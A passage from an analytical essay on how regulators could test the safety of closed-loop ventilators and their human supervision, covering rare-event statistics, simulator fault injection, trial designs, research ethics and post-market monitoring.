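For 392 days, *r* is 3/392, or about 7.7 serious events per 1,000 days. Seeing no serious events in that time rules out only higher rates, with 95% confidence. A unit with 12 ventilated patients has about 4,400 ventilator-days a year, so it could have more than 30 serious events a year and still be consistent with the study's result.

The real limit may be higher, because days from the same patient are not independent. A patient with a good pulse signal on Monday will probably have one on Tuesday too. If the 392 days carry only as much information as 200 independent days, the limit rises to 15 per 1,000.

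| Rate to exclude | Days needed if no event occurs | Days needed if one event occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 7.7 per 1,000 days | 390 | 620 |
| 1 per 1,000 days | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 per 10,000 days | 30,000 | 47,000 |

Investigators can also report only the safety problems they recognise. If a patient's pneumonia went unnoticed for six hours because the ventilator kept SpO2 normal, the study might well record that day as free of safety issues.

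Showing that one arrangement is safer than another takes even more patients. Suppose serious preventable harm affects 1% of patients, and better supervision would halve that to 0.5%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of patients in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

With *p*₁ = 0.01 and *p*₂ = 0.005, this is 7.84 × 0.0149 / 0.000025, or about 4,700 patients per group. The trial would need about 9,400 patients in total, nearly eight times as many as ACTiVE analysed. About 47 patients would be harmed in one group and 24 in the other.

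A manufacturer might instead want to show that less supervision is not much worse. If harm affects 1% of patients under both arrangements, a trial needs about 6,200 patients per group to rule out an increase of 0.5 percentage points.

Supervision is also difficult to randomise patient by patient. A nurse can't easily be vigilant with one patient and relaxed with the next, so investigators would have to assign whole units. Patients in the same unit share staff and habits, so each additional patient adds less information. This multiplies the required number of patients by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of patients per unit and ρ measures how alike patients in the same unit are. With 200 patients per unit and a ρ of only 0.005, the factor is about 2. The trial of better supervision would then need 9,400 patients, or 47 units, in each group.

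Such a trial is possible, but no company is likely to run one before selling its first ventilator. Regulators will have to rely on a combination of smaller studies in which the relevant events are more common.

### Injecting faults and timing the rescue

The simplest way to produce enough rare faults to study is to cause them in a simulator. In the full-shift test described earlier, a nurse would look after two simulated patients, and a fault would start at an unannounced time. Connecting a real ventilator to the simulated patient would give regulators timing data they can use, because the computer can calculate when the patient would come to harm and the researchers can record when the nurse corrects the fault.

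These invented results show why the average response is a poor pass mark.

| Injected fault | Time until harm | Typical rescue | Slowest 1 in 20 rescues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing tube disconnected | 2 minutes | 1.2 minutes | More than 3.5 minutes |
| SpO2 signal lost, FiO2 frozen too low | 10 minutes | 2 minutes | More than 7 minutes |
| SpO2 reading four points too high | 8 hours | 5 hours | Not within the shift |

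Typical nurses act in time in every row, but the slowest do so only when the signal is lost. For the disconnected tube, the manufacturer could try a faster alarm or restrict the device to rooms where someone is always nearby. For the inaccurate oximeter, it could make the ventilator require a blood sample soon after automatic control starts.

A regulator could require 95% confidence that staff rescue at least 95% of patients in time. That takes 59 tests without a failure, since 0.95 multiplied by itself 59 times is just under 0.05. If one test fails, it takes 93 tests. If each nurse can face only one surprise fault, testing six faults separately would require at least 354 nurses. That is far fewer than the 7,430 patients in the planned SEDASYS study, and companies could reduce the number by grouping similar faults.

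The tests should include shifts with no fault, because otherwise a nurse who switches to manual control at every small change would get a perfect score.

A simulator is also the only place where researchers can remove the clinician completely. They can run the same faults with nobody responding and count how many the automatic safeguards catch. By comparing this count with the nurses' results, they can calculate *p* and *a*, the two quantities from the start of this analysis, for the same machine and the same faults.

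But simulation can't show how often faults occur in hospitals. Nurses in a study also know they are being watched, and one shift can't reproduce the trust that builds up over a year of the automation working well. Nurses who succeed in the simulator have therefore shown that they can rescue patients under fairly favourable conditions, though failure there would be good reason to doubt the safeguard.

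### The same machine under different supervision

To find out what supervision adds in real patients, investigators would have to keep the closed-loop ventilator the same in every unit and change what the clinicians do. Half the units could supervise it as usual, while the other half also had an alarm for rising oxygen support, scheduled blood samples and a named second responder. Units could swap after six months so that each served as its own comparison.

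Investigators would learn more by measuring how long staff take to recognise a problem than by counting deaths. The ventilator's log can show when FiO2 began a sustained rise, and the notes can show when someone first examined the patient because of it. Almost every unit would have such episodes, so a trial of moderate size could detect a difference of an hour or two. Investigators would still have to show that the earlier examination helped the patient.

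This design compares two levels of supervision, so it would estimate how much the extra measures add to *s*, the number of percentage points by which supervision lowers the death rate. It would not estimate the total value of *s*, because every patient would still have a nurse.

The early SEDASYS studies came close to this design. According to the FDA, an anaesthesiologist operated the machine for 48 patients, and then a physician and nurse operated it for another 48 while an anaesthesiologist stayed in the room. The average low-oxygen scores, 6 and 12, did not differ significantly. But scores varied so much between patients that the studies could reliably have detected only a difference of about 26 or more. The order was also fixed, so what the investigators learned in the first stage could have helped them in the second. The FDA still accepted the two studies as sufficient evidence to run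 the main trial without an anaesthesiologist.

An expert on standby who steps in only when necessary could also be useful in intensive care. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether nurses can safely check stable patients on automatic control every two hours instead of every hour. A separate clinician could follow those patients on independent monitors and step in at limits set well short of harm, such as an FiO2 above 0.6 that nobody has acted on for 30 minutes. How often the clinician has to step in would indicate how often the lighter supervision fails.

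The count would overestimate harm, because some of those patients would have recovered anyway or their own nurse would have noticed a little later. It could also be too low if the nurses try harder because they know about the observer. Even so, the study would measure failed supervision without leaving patients unprotected.

Staffing in a study has to match staffing in the hospitals that will use the device. If each other patient needs a nurse's full attention for 10 minutes an hour, a nurse with two patients is unavailable to the patient on the closed-loop device about 17% of the time, and a nurse with three about 33% of the time. A study with one nurse per patient would miss this problem. Regulators could require the label to state the staffing levels at which the company tested the device, including at night. They could also treat any claim that the device lets nurses care for more patients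 as a new use that needs its own evidence.

### Trials that would be unethical

A trial that removed clinicians from the bedside would most directly test whether their oversight makes patients safer, but researchers can't expose patients to a serious risk just to measure it. People on ventilators also usually can't consent in advance, and they can't withdraw later.

| Study | Acceptable? | Reason |
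|---|---|---|
| Closed-loop ventilation with no clinician allowed to intervene | No | Staff would have to watch preventable harm happen |
| Deliberate faults in a real patient's ventilator | No | The patient faces added risk and gains nothing |
| Delaying the response to real alarms to measure the effect | No | Staff would withhold help they know the patient may need |
| Switching off existing alarms in one group | Generally no | It removes a protection that patients already have |
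| Usual supervision compared with extra safeguards | Yes | No group gets less than normal care |
| Fewer routine checks, with independent backup | Possibly | It needs good simulator results, stable patients and strict stopping rules |

The last row differs from the others in whether clinicians are uncertain about the answer. Nobody knows whether hourly checks of a stable patient on automatic oxygen are better than two-hourly checks plus a good alarm, but a patient with a disconnected tube clearly needs help immediately.

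Animal experiments can answer part of the question. The experiment in three pigs, in which nobody adjusted five automated treatments for 72 hours, could not have been done in people. Researchers could deliberately introduce faults in a similar experiment and see how the animals fare when nobody intervenes. But animals' lungs and drug responses differ from people's, and such a study would provide no information about nurses.

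### Overrides, staged release and the years after sale

Once hospitals use the device, its logs can replace some of the guesswork. Each time a clinician switches to manual control, the machine could record the previous hour's readings and prompt the clinician to select a reason with a single touch. A regulator could use these records, together with the independent review of overrides suggested earlier, to count unneeded interventions, which hardly any study reports, and to measure the time from the start of a fault to the response.

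An override log can't reveal faults that everyone missed, because a missed fault leaves no override. Comparing two sources gives an estimate of how many were missed. Suppose a computer search of the logs finds 40 episodes in which a patient's lungs worsened while SpO2 stayed normal, and staff separately reported 20 episodes, including 16 of those 40 (40%). If the two methods work independently, the total is about 40 × 20/16, or 50, so about six were found by neither method. Severe episodes are easier to find by either method, so the methods aren't fully independent and the true total is probably higher.

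Staged release would limit the harm if earlier tests had missed something. A company might start with five units, each with an extra clinician overseeing the machines. With ten ventilated patients per unit, the five units would reach 3,000 ventilator-days in two months. If staff missed no serious faults in that time, the company could rule out a rate above one missed fault per 1,000 ventilator-days with the extra clinician present. It could then expand to 50 units with ordinary staffing, which would reach 30,000 ventilator-days in another two months.

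Complacency and loss of skill develop over months, so 30,000 ventilator-days from 50 units in their first two months can't show how staff will behave in the second year. A regulator should therefore set a minimum period as well as a minimum number of ventilator-days, and repeat the simulator tests with nurses who have used the device for a year.

Regulators monitoring these systems after sale also need to know how much they are used. Ten reports of harm in 1,000 ventilator-days are more worrying than ten in a million, but a voluntary report usually describes only the incident. Connected ventilators could report the number of days in automatic mode, each fallback, and how long staff took to respond. Hospitals would have to protect patients' privacy and avoid using the response times to punish individual nurses, who might otherwise learn to silence an alarm quickly and deal with the patient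 later.

Even good monitoring can't prove that supervision caused an improvement. If harm falls after a company adds an alarm, the hospitals may also have hired more nurses or begun treating healthier patients. Introducing the alarm to hospitals in random order, some six months before others, would make the comparison much fairer at little extra cost. This would be ethical as long as nobody knew whether the alarm helped. If early results showed it prevented serious harm, the company would have to give it to the remaining hospitals immediately.
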